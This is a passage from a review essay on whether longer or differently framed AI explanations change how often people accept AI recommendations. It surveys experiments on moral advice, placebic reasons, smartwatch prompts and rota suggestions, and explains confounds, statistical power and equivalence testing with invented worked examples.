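
or about a tenth of a standard deviation in acceptance. Other routes would add a little to this.

Random assignment tested only the first link in the chain. The other two are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and someone who liked the website would probably have rated assurance, competence and acceptance highly. Extra detail could also put people off in ways the chain leaves out. A driver who learns exactly how an insurer uses her driving data may feel she understands the system very well and decide to buy her insurance elsewhere. To find out whether acceptance rose, the researchers would have to compare how many people in each group took the plan or the insurance.

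## The case that a short explanation, or none, does as well

A short explanation, or none, could persuade as many people as a long one for either of two reasons. The recommendation itself may be what persuades people, so that a visitor takes the river path simply because an AI suggested it. In that case, people should accept advice equally often with and without reasons. Or long explanations may put people off, so that a visitor given a full page of reasons finds it tiresome and ignores the advice. Acceptance should then fall as the explanation takes more effort to read.

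### Moral advice with the argument removed

The evidence that a recommendation can persuade without reasons comes mainly from moral dilemmas. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers on each side. Each participant saw one of these answers, then judged either the footbridge case or one in which someone can switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person.

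People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it, and in the footbridge case the advice reversed the majority's judgment. 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice. But the judgments they said they would have made on their own also leaned toward the advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its influence. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers excluded everyone who could not correctly identify both the advice and the advisor. People who barely notice advice are probably less influenced by it, so the effect on all the recruits may have been smaller.

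Every answer in that experiment included an argument, so either the recommendation itself or the argument may have swayed people. In 2025, Krügel and colleagues separated the two by deleting the argument for some participants. They divided 1,269 people into eight groups, varying whether the advice was for or against pushing the stranger, whether it came from ChatGPT or a human moral advisor, and whether it included an argument.

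Participants did not accept advice more readily when it came with an argument. This was also true when they believed the advice came from a human moral advisor. The researchers had reasoned that arguments might be why people follow a chatbot, since it has little moral authority but can produce plausible arguments.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma. Both answers to the footbridge case are uncomfortable, and someone who adopts the advisor's answer can stop thinking about it. This would explain why adding an argument made no difference with either advisor, since any advice offers a way out. But the comparison between reasoned and unreasoned advice doesn't test this interpretation. A direct test would check whether advice has more influence on people who feel torn than on people who find the case easy. In the title of the 2025 paper,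 ChatGPT's advice "drives" moral judgments. Their 2026 version in *AI and Ethics*, *Justification optional*, is more cautious, claiming that the advice "can still influence" judgments and "might" offer an escape.

Another possible explanation is that readers already know the arguments. Most people can think of both the utilitarian case for pushing the stranger and the Kantian case against it, so deleting the argument takes little information away from them. But nobody can work out from "take the river path" that the path is shaded. If this explanation is right, reasons should matter much more in a choice of route.

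### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found a similar result for everyday choices with less at stake. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in the UK answered a dilemma of this kind, read a chatbot's advice to take the more selfish option, and answered again.

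One group read good reasons for the advice. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the text about as long but added no reasons. The third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Advice without reasons moved people's answers 6.9 points toward the selfish option. The published averages imply a shift of about 9.9 points with good reasons. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published tests, runs from about −1 to 7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the advice. Good reasons did improve people's opinion of the chatbot. People who read them rated it most trustworthy, and people who read absurd reasons rated it least trustworthy.

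The absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and say it needs further study. They conclude that people follow an AI's recommendation when the advice "seems good enough", without weighing the reasons for themselves. The shift away from absurd advice counts against the idea that people only want a way out of a dilemma, because such advice offers one too.

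The chatbot's record seemed to matter less than its current advice. In an earlier experiment, Landes and colleagues first gave people either sensible or irrelevant advice from the chatbot on other questions. People trusted the chatbot much less when its first advice was irrelevant, but its later advice influenced them about as much.

If people only check advice for obvious faults, a longer explanation gives them more to object to. Suppose each reason has an independent 3% chance of striking a visitor as wrong. About 6% of visitors would find a fault in an explanation with two reasons, and about 46% would in one with 20. A long explanation could persuade fewer people than a short one even if nearly all of it were sound. However, a reason about sentient laptops is far worse than most of what a chatbot would write about a walk, and a merely weak reason may not put anyone off.

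### Explanations that hospital staff valued

The hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* also liked explanations, but they did not accept more advice when it came with one. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants, who draw up staff rotas, and four nurses. Each person considered six suggested changes to a rota with explanations and six without. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

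| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 |

None of these differences was significant. In interviews, though, 11 people described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three people had not noticed the explanations, and a few complained of too much text even though each explanation was short. The researchers compare the result to studies of placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information.

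The researchers acknowledge that the small sample limited the study's statistical power and report no power calculation. With 16 people, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the correlation between people's acceptance in the two conditions was 0.5, that difference would be about 1.2 of the six suggestions, or 20 percentage points. The test would probably not have detected a 10-point increase in acceptance from an explanation.

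People who felt less sure of their decisions accepted more suggestions. This fits the idea that a recommendation relieves people of a decision they find hard, although a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence. Some of the suggestions could also be judged partly on objective grounds, since a planner can check whether a change fixes a breach of working-hours rules, while deciding whose wishes should come first is more subjective.

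### Why one missing reason says little about 500 words

These results are all compatible with the view that longer explanations persuade more, because none of the studies compared a short explanation with a long one. Krügel and colleagues compared no argument with a short one, the hospital researchers compared no explanation with a few words, and Landes and colleagues deliberately kept the length the same.

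Each reason in an explanation could have an effect too small to detect, even if many reasons together have a large one. Suppose an AI recommends a river path to 100 visitors who would take the high street without an explanation, and each reason it gives persuades another three of them to take the path. One reason would raise acceptance by 3 percentage points, which an experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss, and ten reasons would raise it by 30. Comparing no reasons with one would therefore suggest that explanations are useless, even though comparing one with ten would show a large effect.

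This reply fails if people stop considering the question once they have a recommendation. Someone who adopts the AI's answer to escape a dilemma doesn't need ten arguments and probably won't read them. Whether long explanations have an effect therefore depends on why people followed advice given without reasons, which the footbridge experiment doesn't establish.

In other subjective decisions, there is more reason to doubt that the recommendation alone influences people. Explanations increased acceptance in Maehigashi and Yamada's study of route choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* found that mentioning a benefit or other people's choices had a larger effect than any effect of length consistent with its data. Both results make sense if people need to be given information about a route or product but can supply their own for the footbridge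 dilemma.

### The cost of reading

At 240 words a minute, a visitor needs about 6 seconds to read a 25-word explanation, 12 seconds for 50 words and just over two minutes for 500. The high street is only five minutes quicker than the river path, so reading the longest explanation would use up more than two-fifths of the time she could save.

A visitor who thought about it carefully would read the explanation only if

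chance that it changes her choice × value of the better choice > cost of reading it

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the explanation will change her mind, and that choosing the better route is worth five minutes to her. The expected benefit of reading is then 30 seconds. That justifies reading the 50-word explanation but not the 500-word one, unless she expects the longer one to be far more likely to change her mind. She might also skim the longer one for the one fact she cares about, which would take less time than its word count suggests.

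If she doesn't read the explanation, she still has to choose a route. She may follow the AI because that takes the least effort, or keep the route she already preferred. The content of an explanation therefore matters less when reading it takes a lot of effort, but that effort does not by itself lower acceptance. Acceptance would fall if the long text annoyed her, or if she put off the decision and never came back to it.

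Longer reading time doesn't always make people less likely to accept a recommendation, and it can be a sign that the explanation is working. Spillner and colleagues found that written texts and bar charts held people's attention longer than other types of explanation and were more likely to change their minds. Reading for longer may have persuaded people, or they may have taken longer because they were already reconsidering. People with experience of AI were harder to sway with written explanations, which might reflect better judgment or just more scepticism.

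### Short explanations on a smartwatch

Reading is unusually hard on a watch, because the screen is tiny and the wearer is often doing something else. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for this setting. The researchers asked 44 people to watch 30-second videos filmed with head-mounted cameras and imagine they were wearing the camera. A simulated watch next to the video then recommended something to do on a digital device, such as opening a video tutorial on organising a pantry. Participants decided whether the recommendation met the wearer's needs and accepted or dismissed it.

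Each person judged 40 recommendations, 10 in each of four conditions. The watch gave no explanation in the first condition and a prose explanation in the second. The third used a structured explanation, with icons and short entries for the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth used the same structured format but showed the explanation automatically only when the AI's confidence in its recommendation was low, and otherwise hid it behind a button.

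The table shows how each kind of explanation compared with no explanation. Trust ratings were on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Acceptance rate | Time to decide | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | −0.4 points | +4.6 seconds | +0.41 |
| Structured, always visible | +6.8 points | +1.9 seconds | +0.45 |
| Structured, sometimes hidden | +0.9 points | +2.7 seconds | No significant difference |

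Only the structured explanation that was always visible increased acceptance. Acceptance was about 7 percentage points higher with it than with either prose or no explanation, a difference of about 30 of the 440 decisions in each condition. These differences were significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so a repeat of the study could easily find a smaller effect or none.

Prose increased trust about as much as the structured explanation did, but acceptance was almost the same as with no explanation. People also took the longest with prose and rated it as more mentally demanding to read. These results seem to support the idea that text hinders acceptance. The researchers suggest that the icons led to higher acceptance because people could take them in quickly and had less time to overthink. But people decided fastest with no explanation and accepted fewer recommendations than with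 the icons, so speed alone can't explain the result. The structured explanation must have given people something useful or reassuring, and perhaps they found it only when it took little effort to read.

People did not clearly prefer the format whose recommendations they accepted most often. In interviews, 24 of the 44 participants praised the prose for its more comprehensive information, and 31 said it read like human speech and was easy to understand, but 30 complained that it had too much text. Twenty-three found the icons or the links between them hard to follow. Satisfaction with the explanation was half a point lower for the visible structured version than for prose, a difference just short of significance (p = .053).

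The prose explanations, which this study counted as a lot of text, were very short. The researchers told the language model to keep them within 25 words so that they would take up the same space as the structured ones. That is the length of the shortest river-path explanation, so the study can't show whether 500 words put people off more than 50. It mainly compares two ways of presenting a small amount of information.

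The result for prose is also ambiguous. If 25 words persuade no more people than a bare recommendation, explanations may be unnecessary. But 25 words may be too few to have much effect, as Maehigashi and Yamada's results for their shortest text suggest.

The result may also not carry over to everyday life. Participants sat at a desktop computer and judged what a stranger needed, rather than making decisions for themselves while walking or cooking. They may have been more patient and curious than people wearing a real watch. The AI also had low confidence in half of its recommendations, which an independent check had found less likely to be right, so some of the extra recommendations people accepted may have been poor. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues warn that trust gained through icons may come from their simplicity rather than from understanding.

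### Detailed explanations and the feeling of being in charge

People may also resist a long explanation because it makes them feel that the AI has already made the decision. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with 557 students, most of them studying business. Each student read scenarios on topics such as hiring, budgeting and choosing a supplier, along with an AI's recommendation. About half the students saw a brief statement, and the others saw six to eight bullet points explaining the AI's reasoning.

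After each scenario, the students rated seven statements about how much the decision would be their own, such as "I would have control over the final outcome". On a five-point scale, their average rating was 3.73 with the detailed explanations and 3.84 with the brief ones, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings were lower with detailed explanations in all six scenarios that the researchers tested separately, but the difference was significant in only two.

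The effect also seemed to depend on personality. Students who scored high on openness to experience, a trait that includes intellectual curiosity, felt slightly more in charge with the detailed explanations (3.95 against 3.89), while those who scored low felt less in charge (3.64 against 3.80). The researchers examined several traits as well as age and gender, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

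The study is often relevant to arguments about length because it compared brief explanations with much fuller ones. But it asked students how they would feel about a decision and did not record whether they would follow the recommendation. When Margondai and colleagues report that AI acceptance did not suffer, they mean that the two groups gave similar answers to general questions about working with AI, such as how capable and confident it made them feel. Someone who feels positive about working with AI can still reject its choice of supplier.

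A weaker sense of control could raise or lower acceptance. Margondai and colleagues suggest that six to eight reasons may act as an anchor, making it hard for people to depart from the recommendation even when they disagree. If so, the longer explanation would increase acceptance because people feel less free to refuse. But a student who feels that the AI has taken over the decision might choose a different supplier to regain control.

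## Whether the words or their content and layout make the difference

Margondai and colleagues compared a brief statement with six to eight bullet points, so the students who read more words also read more reasons, in a different layout. The extra reasons and the layout are confounds, meaning that they changed along with length and could themselves have affected acceptance. Most comparisons of short and long explanations have confounds, because lengthening a text always changes something else about it.

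An AI could expand a 25-word explanation for recommending the river path to 75 words by adding reasons, such as the lack of traffic. It could also make an existing reason more specific, by replacing "shaded" with "shaded by lime trees for all but 50 metres", or it could repeat itself. A visitor might find the detail convincing but the repetition tiresome, even if both add the same number of words.

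Longer texts also tend to look and sound different. A chatbot may write 25 words as one sentence but break 75 into bullet points, as in the study of news slant. In a longer text, it may be chattier or add "I'm confident you'll enjoy it", which expresses certainty without giving a reason. Long sentences can make the text harder to read. A longer text also takes more time to read, and the visitor may use the extra seconds to reconsider her own preference, whatever the text contains.

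### Four ways to vary length

Researchers can lengthen an explanation in four main ways.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit in the prompt | Usually only the recommendation | Length and possibly every confound |
| Adding reasons one at a time | The earlier reasons, the tone and the layout | Length and number of reasons |
| Padding a fixed set of reasons | The reasons | Length and repetition |
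| Hiding part of the text behind a button | The full text | How much people see without clicking |

A word limit is the easiest way to vary length and the closest to everyday use, since someone who asks a chatbot for a shorter answer lets it decide what to cut. A company can use this method to learn what would happen if its chatbot wrote more, but not why. Steyvers and colleagues removed one confound by varying length and stated certainty separately, but their longer explanations still had room for more arguments.

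Researchers can add reasons one at a time and plot acceptance against the number of reasons. If the strongest reasons always come first, the curve will flatten because the later reasons are weaker, even if an equally good tenth reason would have as much effect as the first. Researchers can avoid this by varying the order. Three reasons have six possible orders, and if equal numbers of people read each one, every reason appears equally often in every position. Even with varied orders, explanations with more reasons still have more words.

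Padding lengthens a text without changing the reasons it gives, and Wood and colleagues used it in their study of arguments about the environment. But padding can irritate people, so if a padded text persuades no more people than a short one, length may have no effect, or the repetition may have cancelled out its benefit.

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that people see a step-by-step rationale without asking for it. In the study, 68 people received a language model's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. They accepted the answer 89% of the time when the rationale appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a delay, and 88% when they had to click to see it. The differences were not significant, but with about 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of several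 points. The answer itself also included a short reason, so people who never clicked still read an explanation.

In such a study, researchers should compare everyone who had the button, whether or not they clicked it, with everyone who saw the full text. People who click may be more curious or more doubtful than people who don't, so comparing clickers with non-clickers would mix the effect of the text with the effect of their attitudes.

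### One recommendation in three versions

Each explanation below could follow the recommendation "take the river path". All three begin with the same 25 words.

| Version | Explanation | Words | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Trees shade almost the whole river path, so you will stay cool even on a hot afternoon, whereas the high street is in full sun. | 25 | 1 |
| Padded | Trees shade almost the whole river path, so you will stay cool even on a hot afternoon, whereas the high street is in full sun. Shade is worth considering when you choose where to walk. On the river path, the trees will keep the sun off you nearly all of the way. On the high street, there is no protection from the sun. For a cooler walk, the shaded route is the one to take. | 75 | 1 |
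| Three reasons | Trees shade almost the whole river path, so you will stay cool even on a hot afternoon, whereas the high street is in full sun. The path is also free of traffic apart from one crossing, so you can talk without raising your voice, whereas buses use the high street. It is flat from the station to the museum, which makes it easier with a suitcase or pushchair, whereas the high street crosses a hill. | 75 | 3 |

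Comparing the short version with the padded one tests length, because shade is the only reason in both. Comparing the padded version with the three-reason one tests content, because both have 75 words. Comparing the short version with the three-reason one tests both at once, and the overall difference in acceptance is the sum of the two parts:

three reasons − short = (padded − short) + (three reasons − padded)

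Suppose that 60% of visitors accept the recommendation with the short text, 62% with the padded text and 74% with three reasons. The extra words then add 2 points and the extra reasons add 12. A researcher who tested only the short and three-reason texts would find only that acceptance rose by 14 points when the length tripled. If 73% had accepted the recommendation with the padded text, length would account for 13 of those 14 points.

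The comparison of content is also complicated because a visitor with a heavy suitcase may respond only to the hill. A text giving that one reason would then persuade her as well as a text giving three. The researcher could check this by adding two more 25-word texts, one about traffic and one about the hill.

### A reason with no information in it

A placebic explanation has only the form of a reason, so it separates form from content more sharply than a padded text, which still contains a real reason. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment at a university copying machine in New York. As each of 120 people was about to start copying, an experimenter asked to go first with 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies",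 or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The two reasons are almost the same length, at six and five words.

The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
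| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| All requests | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference, while the real one seemed to help, though the effect was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree to small favours out of habit if the request comes with anything that sounds like a reason, but think about the reason when the favour takes some effort.

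The evidence for this well-known result is weak. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts the effect of the placebic reason across all requests at 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. For small favours alone, the effect was 33 points with a standard error of 14, but this was one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. The gap between the effects for small and large favours was also 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so even the claim that the size of the favour matters is uncertain. One of the two experimenters also knew the study's hypothesis.

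*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984), a partial replication, did not reproduce the result. In one experiment, 82 people at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick". These are about equally long, so people must have paid attention to what the reasons meant. However, Folkes used different wording from the original study, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

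Even if the effect is real, it would appear when comparing no explanation with a one-sentence explanation. It couldn't by itself make 500 words about the river path more persuasive than 50, because both explanations have the form of a reason.

### Placebic and bogus explanations from AI

Between 2019 and 2024, several small studies tested empty or misleading explanations with simple or simulated AI systems. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they introduced methods that researchers could still use to study the effect of length.

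Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with an app. In the scenario, she wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the 10 people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the 10 who read placebic explanations and four of the 10 who read real ones. An exact test comparing the group without explanations to either of the other groups gives a p-value of about .09, so the difference could be due to chance.

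The placebic text also had some content. People read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The four who chose it in the real-explanation group cited the high certainty that the app displayed, which is another confound. The real explanations were also longer. In English translation, the request for age, weight and height has 14 words in the placebic version and 42 in the real one, yet no more people followed the recommendation after reading the longer, more informative texts. With 10 people in each group, this is only weak evidence. Eiband and colleagues recommended that future studies include a placebic baseline, because comparing a real explanation with none can't show whether people responded to its content.

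*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that content did matter, as people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This was a judgment about the system, not a decision to accept its answer.

A bogus explanation, unlike a placebic one, gives a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were wrong. For one group, the researchers picked a random line of each song's lyrics and had ChatGPT write an explanation as if that line had decided the prediction. The example they print is about 120 words long.

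People who read bogus explanations reported slightly higher trust in the AI than people who read none (medians of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2). But fewer of them ever switched to the AI's answer (7 of 40, compared with 10 of 40). This suggests that an explanation can improve people's opinion of an AI without making them follow it, but none of the differences in switching were significant. When the AI disagreed with them, both groups switched 8% of the time on average, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. No participant remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly couldn't hear.

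In *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these early studies, 225 people rated their agreement with an AI's labels for blurred pictures. The label "This is a trophy" appeared with no reason, with the placebic reason "because it looks like a trophy", or with a real reason that mentioned a gold-colored cup and a white base. The drawback in the title, that detailed explanations can reduce agreement, applied only to people who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. They agreed more when there was no explanation.

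Placebic and real reasons had similar effects on these people. The estimated influence of comfort with technology was 0.21 with placebic reasons and 0.27 with real ones, and that of proneness to unpleasant emotions was −0.15 and −0.13. This suggests they reacted more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. But Pias and colleagues report no overall effect of the type of explanation. Each picture also had one correct label, which the AI gave 80% of the time.

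#### Swapping explanations between cases

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a better control for length in their experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness*. They generated explanations of at most six bullet points and 200 words for weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same judges assessed each forecast with no explanation, with that week's explanation and with a different week's explanation. Swapping the texts removes only their relevance and keeps their average length, layout and tone the same.

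The judges, the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, estimated how far each forecast was from the truth and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. Their average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. Content may still matter, since the increase was significant for the right explanations (p = .002) but narrowly missed significance for the wrong ones (p = .051). More importantly, people may react differently from language models, since a visitor choosing a walk would notice if the explanation described a different town.

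Other evidence shows that people do respond to content when it is visibly flawed. Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons pushed people away from a chatbot's advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but inconsistencies within an explanation reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. Plausible errors are harder to spot. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which students would drop out. Among those who read written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%.

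### Tone, certainty and layout

A language model can also rewrite an explanation in a different tone while keeping its claims. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, used such rewrites to test the effect of wording in three experiments. Participants rated each item without an explanation, then with one in a neutral tone, and then with the same explanation in an assigned tone, such as formal or humorous. A control group read the neutral text twice.

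In one experiment, 338 people read arguments for controversial proposals, such as school uniforms, and rated how much they agreed with the proposals. The humorous versions lowered agreement compared with the neutral (p = .006), formal (p = .007) and authoritative ones (p = .020). The humorous argument about student debt described cancelling loans as "like giving graduates a financial spa day". Okoso and colleagues suggest that the jokes made the arguments seem less credible.

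Tone had no significant overall effect in the other two experiments. In one, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch invented films. Their average rating had hardly changed when they first saw the neutral text, so there was little effect for a new tone to strengthen or weaken. Older participants, though, tended to raise their ratings after formal adverts and lower them after romantic ones. In the other, 215 people estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend, and changing the tone altered the size of their revisions about equally in every group.

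The result for opinions is good evidence that wording can change a subjective judgment, although the researchers measured agreement on a seven-point scale rather than a choice. Participants had also just read a serious version of the same argument, which may have made the jokes stand out.

The researchers asked for about 50 words in every version, but length changed along with tone. The printed examples about student debt have 28 words in the neutral tone, 37 in the formal one and 43 in the humorous one. The humorous text also leaves out how the debt would be cancelled. Length probably doesn't explain the drop in agreement, because agreement did not differ significantly between the formal and neutral texts.

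A single sentence about certainty can substantially change how often people accept an AI's answer. In their fact-checking study, Sun and colleagues ended some rationales with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and others with a hesitant one of about the same length. People accepted the answer 96% of the time after the confident sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% after the hesitant one. Adding 10 or 11 words therefore raised or lowered acceptance depending on what the words expressed. People also accepted answers more often when the rationale was sound (94%) than when it was flawed but of comparable length (86%).

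The evidence on layout is mixed. Structured explanations increased acceptance on a smartwatch, but prose of similar size did not. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual displays and plain language as explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. All three formats raised total trust ratings. Rules significantly raised scores on five of the six parts of the trust questionnaire, visual displays on three and plain language on only one, so format may matter more than the title suggests. But these ratings don't show whether format changed acceptance.

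### What a study of length should report

Readers can judge whether length caused an effect only if researchers report the actual word count and the number of distinct reasons at each length. The actual word count is necessary because a model may not keep within the limit in its prompt, as happened with the student-debt texts. Ideally, two people count the reasons separately, because a writer can easily mistake a rephrased reason for a new one.

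Quality ratings help show whether the longer texts were also clearer, more specific or more confident. A separate group should give these ratings, as in Wood and colleagues' pretest, because participants who have just accepted a recommendation may rate its explanation more highly. Pias and colleagues asked 60 people to identify blurred pictures and say which features had helped them, then built the real explanations from the features people mentioned most.

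A study also needs several texts at each length. With only one, its effect could come from a lucky phrase or an awkward sentence, and recruiting more participants would not help. If acceptance varies between texts of the same length with a standard deviation of s, and the study uses k texts per length, then the standard error of the difference between two lengths is at least

√(2s² ÷ k)

Suppose s is 5 percentage points. With one text per length, the standard error can't fall below about 7 points even with a million participants, so a true difference of 10 points between 50 and 500 words could easily go undetected. With ten texts per length, the minimum is about 2.2 points. Okoso and colleagues used ten topics in their opinion experiment and rewrote the argument for each topic in every tone, so a single poorly written text is unlikely to explain their result.

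## Whether acceptance really stops rising

Maehigashi and Yamada found no difference in acceptance among explanations of 100, 300 and 1,000 Japanese characters, and concluded that text beyond about 100 characters had no further effect. But the study may have tested too few people to detect a difference. If so, a company that cut its chatbot's explanations to 50 words might find that several fewer visitors in every hundred accepted its recommendations. If acceptance really is level, the company could make that cut without reducing acceptance.

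### What "no significant difference" means

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if two explanation lengths had the same acceptance rate. Researchers usually call the gap significant if this probability is below 5%. A higher probability means only that the data are consistent with equal rates, and the same data might fit a difference of 5 percentage points at least as well.

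Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five had significant results, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

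Psychologists make the same mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

The route-selection results show why "not significantly different" can't mean "equal". People accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but Maehigashi and Yamada don't report higher acceptance with 100 than with 50. If that comparison was also non-significant, reading non-significant as equal would make acceptance at 100 characters equal to acceptance at both 50 and 300, even though those two differ.

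The location of the threshold is uncertain. If acceptance is the same at 100 characters as at 300, the threshold lies between 50 and 100 characters, or roughly 25 to 50 English words. If acceptance is lower at 100 than at 300, people were still responding to extra text beyond 100 characters, and any threshold could be 150 words or more.

### An invented experiment with the same pattern

In an invented example, 800 visitors each make one choice, with 200 reading each length of explanation. Acceptance rises at every step, from 60% with 50 characters to 67% with 100, 72% with 300 and 73% with 1,000.

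The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two lengths is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates and n is the number of people who read each length. For 300 characters against 100, this gives

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.09

or from about −4 to +14 percentage points.

| Characters compared | Difference in acceptance | 95% confidence interval | p |
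|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 50 | +7 points | −2 to +16 | .15 |
| 300 against 50 | +12 points | +3 to +21 | .01 |
| 1,000 against 50 | +13 points | +4 to +22 | .006 |
| 300 against 100 | +5 points | −4 to +14 | .28 |
| 1,000 against 100 | +6 points | −3 to +15 | .19 |
| 1,000 against 300 | +1 point | −8 to +10 | .82 |

Acceptance is significantly higher with the two longest texts than with the 50-character one, and no other pair differs significantly. The data are compatible with a gain of 14 points between 100 and 300 characters, which would be larger than any difference observed in the experiment. A researcher could still summarize the results as a threshold at 100 characters, in almost the same words as the route-selection abstract.

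An experiment with 200 people per length has only about a 19% chance of detecting a true rise in acceptance from 67% to 72%. It would need about 1,330 people per length to have an 80% chance. Correcting for the six comparisons by multiplying each p-value by six makes differences even harder to detect, and only the gap between 50 and 1,000 characters remains significant.

Maehigashi and Yamada compared 100 characters with 300 in both experiments, and two non-significant results are better evidence of a plateau than one. But if the invented experiment were run twice and found a 5-point gap each time, the combined interval would still run from about −1 to +11 points. The actual interval for their experiments may be narrower or wider, depending on how many people took part and how many routes each person chose.

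The news study is a real example of a non-significant result that may hide an effect. If we treat its 372 decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the 7-point gap in final agreement is about −2 to +16 points. The effect became significant when Wang and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers and other differences, so recording first answers can make a study more sensitive without adding participants.

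### Testing whether two lengths are equivalent

To show that acceptance has levelled off, researchers need an equivalence test, a statistical test of whether two conditions differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. This can show that the difference is too small to matter, although no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

Suppose the researchers choose a margin of 5 percentage points. They run one test to rule out a drop in acceptance of 5 points or more, and another to rule out a gain that large. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, they call the two explanation lengths equivalent. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

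Lakens applies this test to a claim that seeing organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. A repeat of the study with 184 people found average judgments of 5.22 after organic food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. The researchers set the margin at 0.384 scale points, based on what the original study could have detected. Both one-sided tests were significant (p = .001 and .004), so the repeat ruled out effects larger than 0.384 points in either direction.

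In the invented experiment, the 90% interval for 300 characters against 100 runs from about −3 to +13 points. Because it includes both zero and 5, the experiment shows neither that the two lengths differ nor that they are equivalent. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. The comparison between 300 and 1,000 characters is also undetermined. Their acceptance rates are only one point apart, but the interval runs from −6 to +8.

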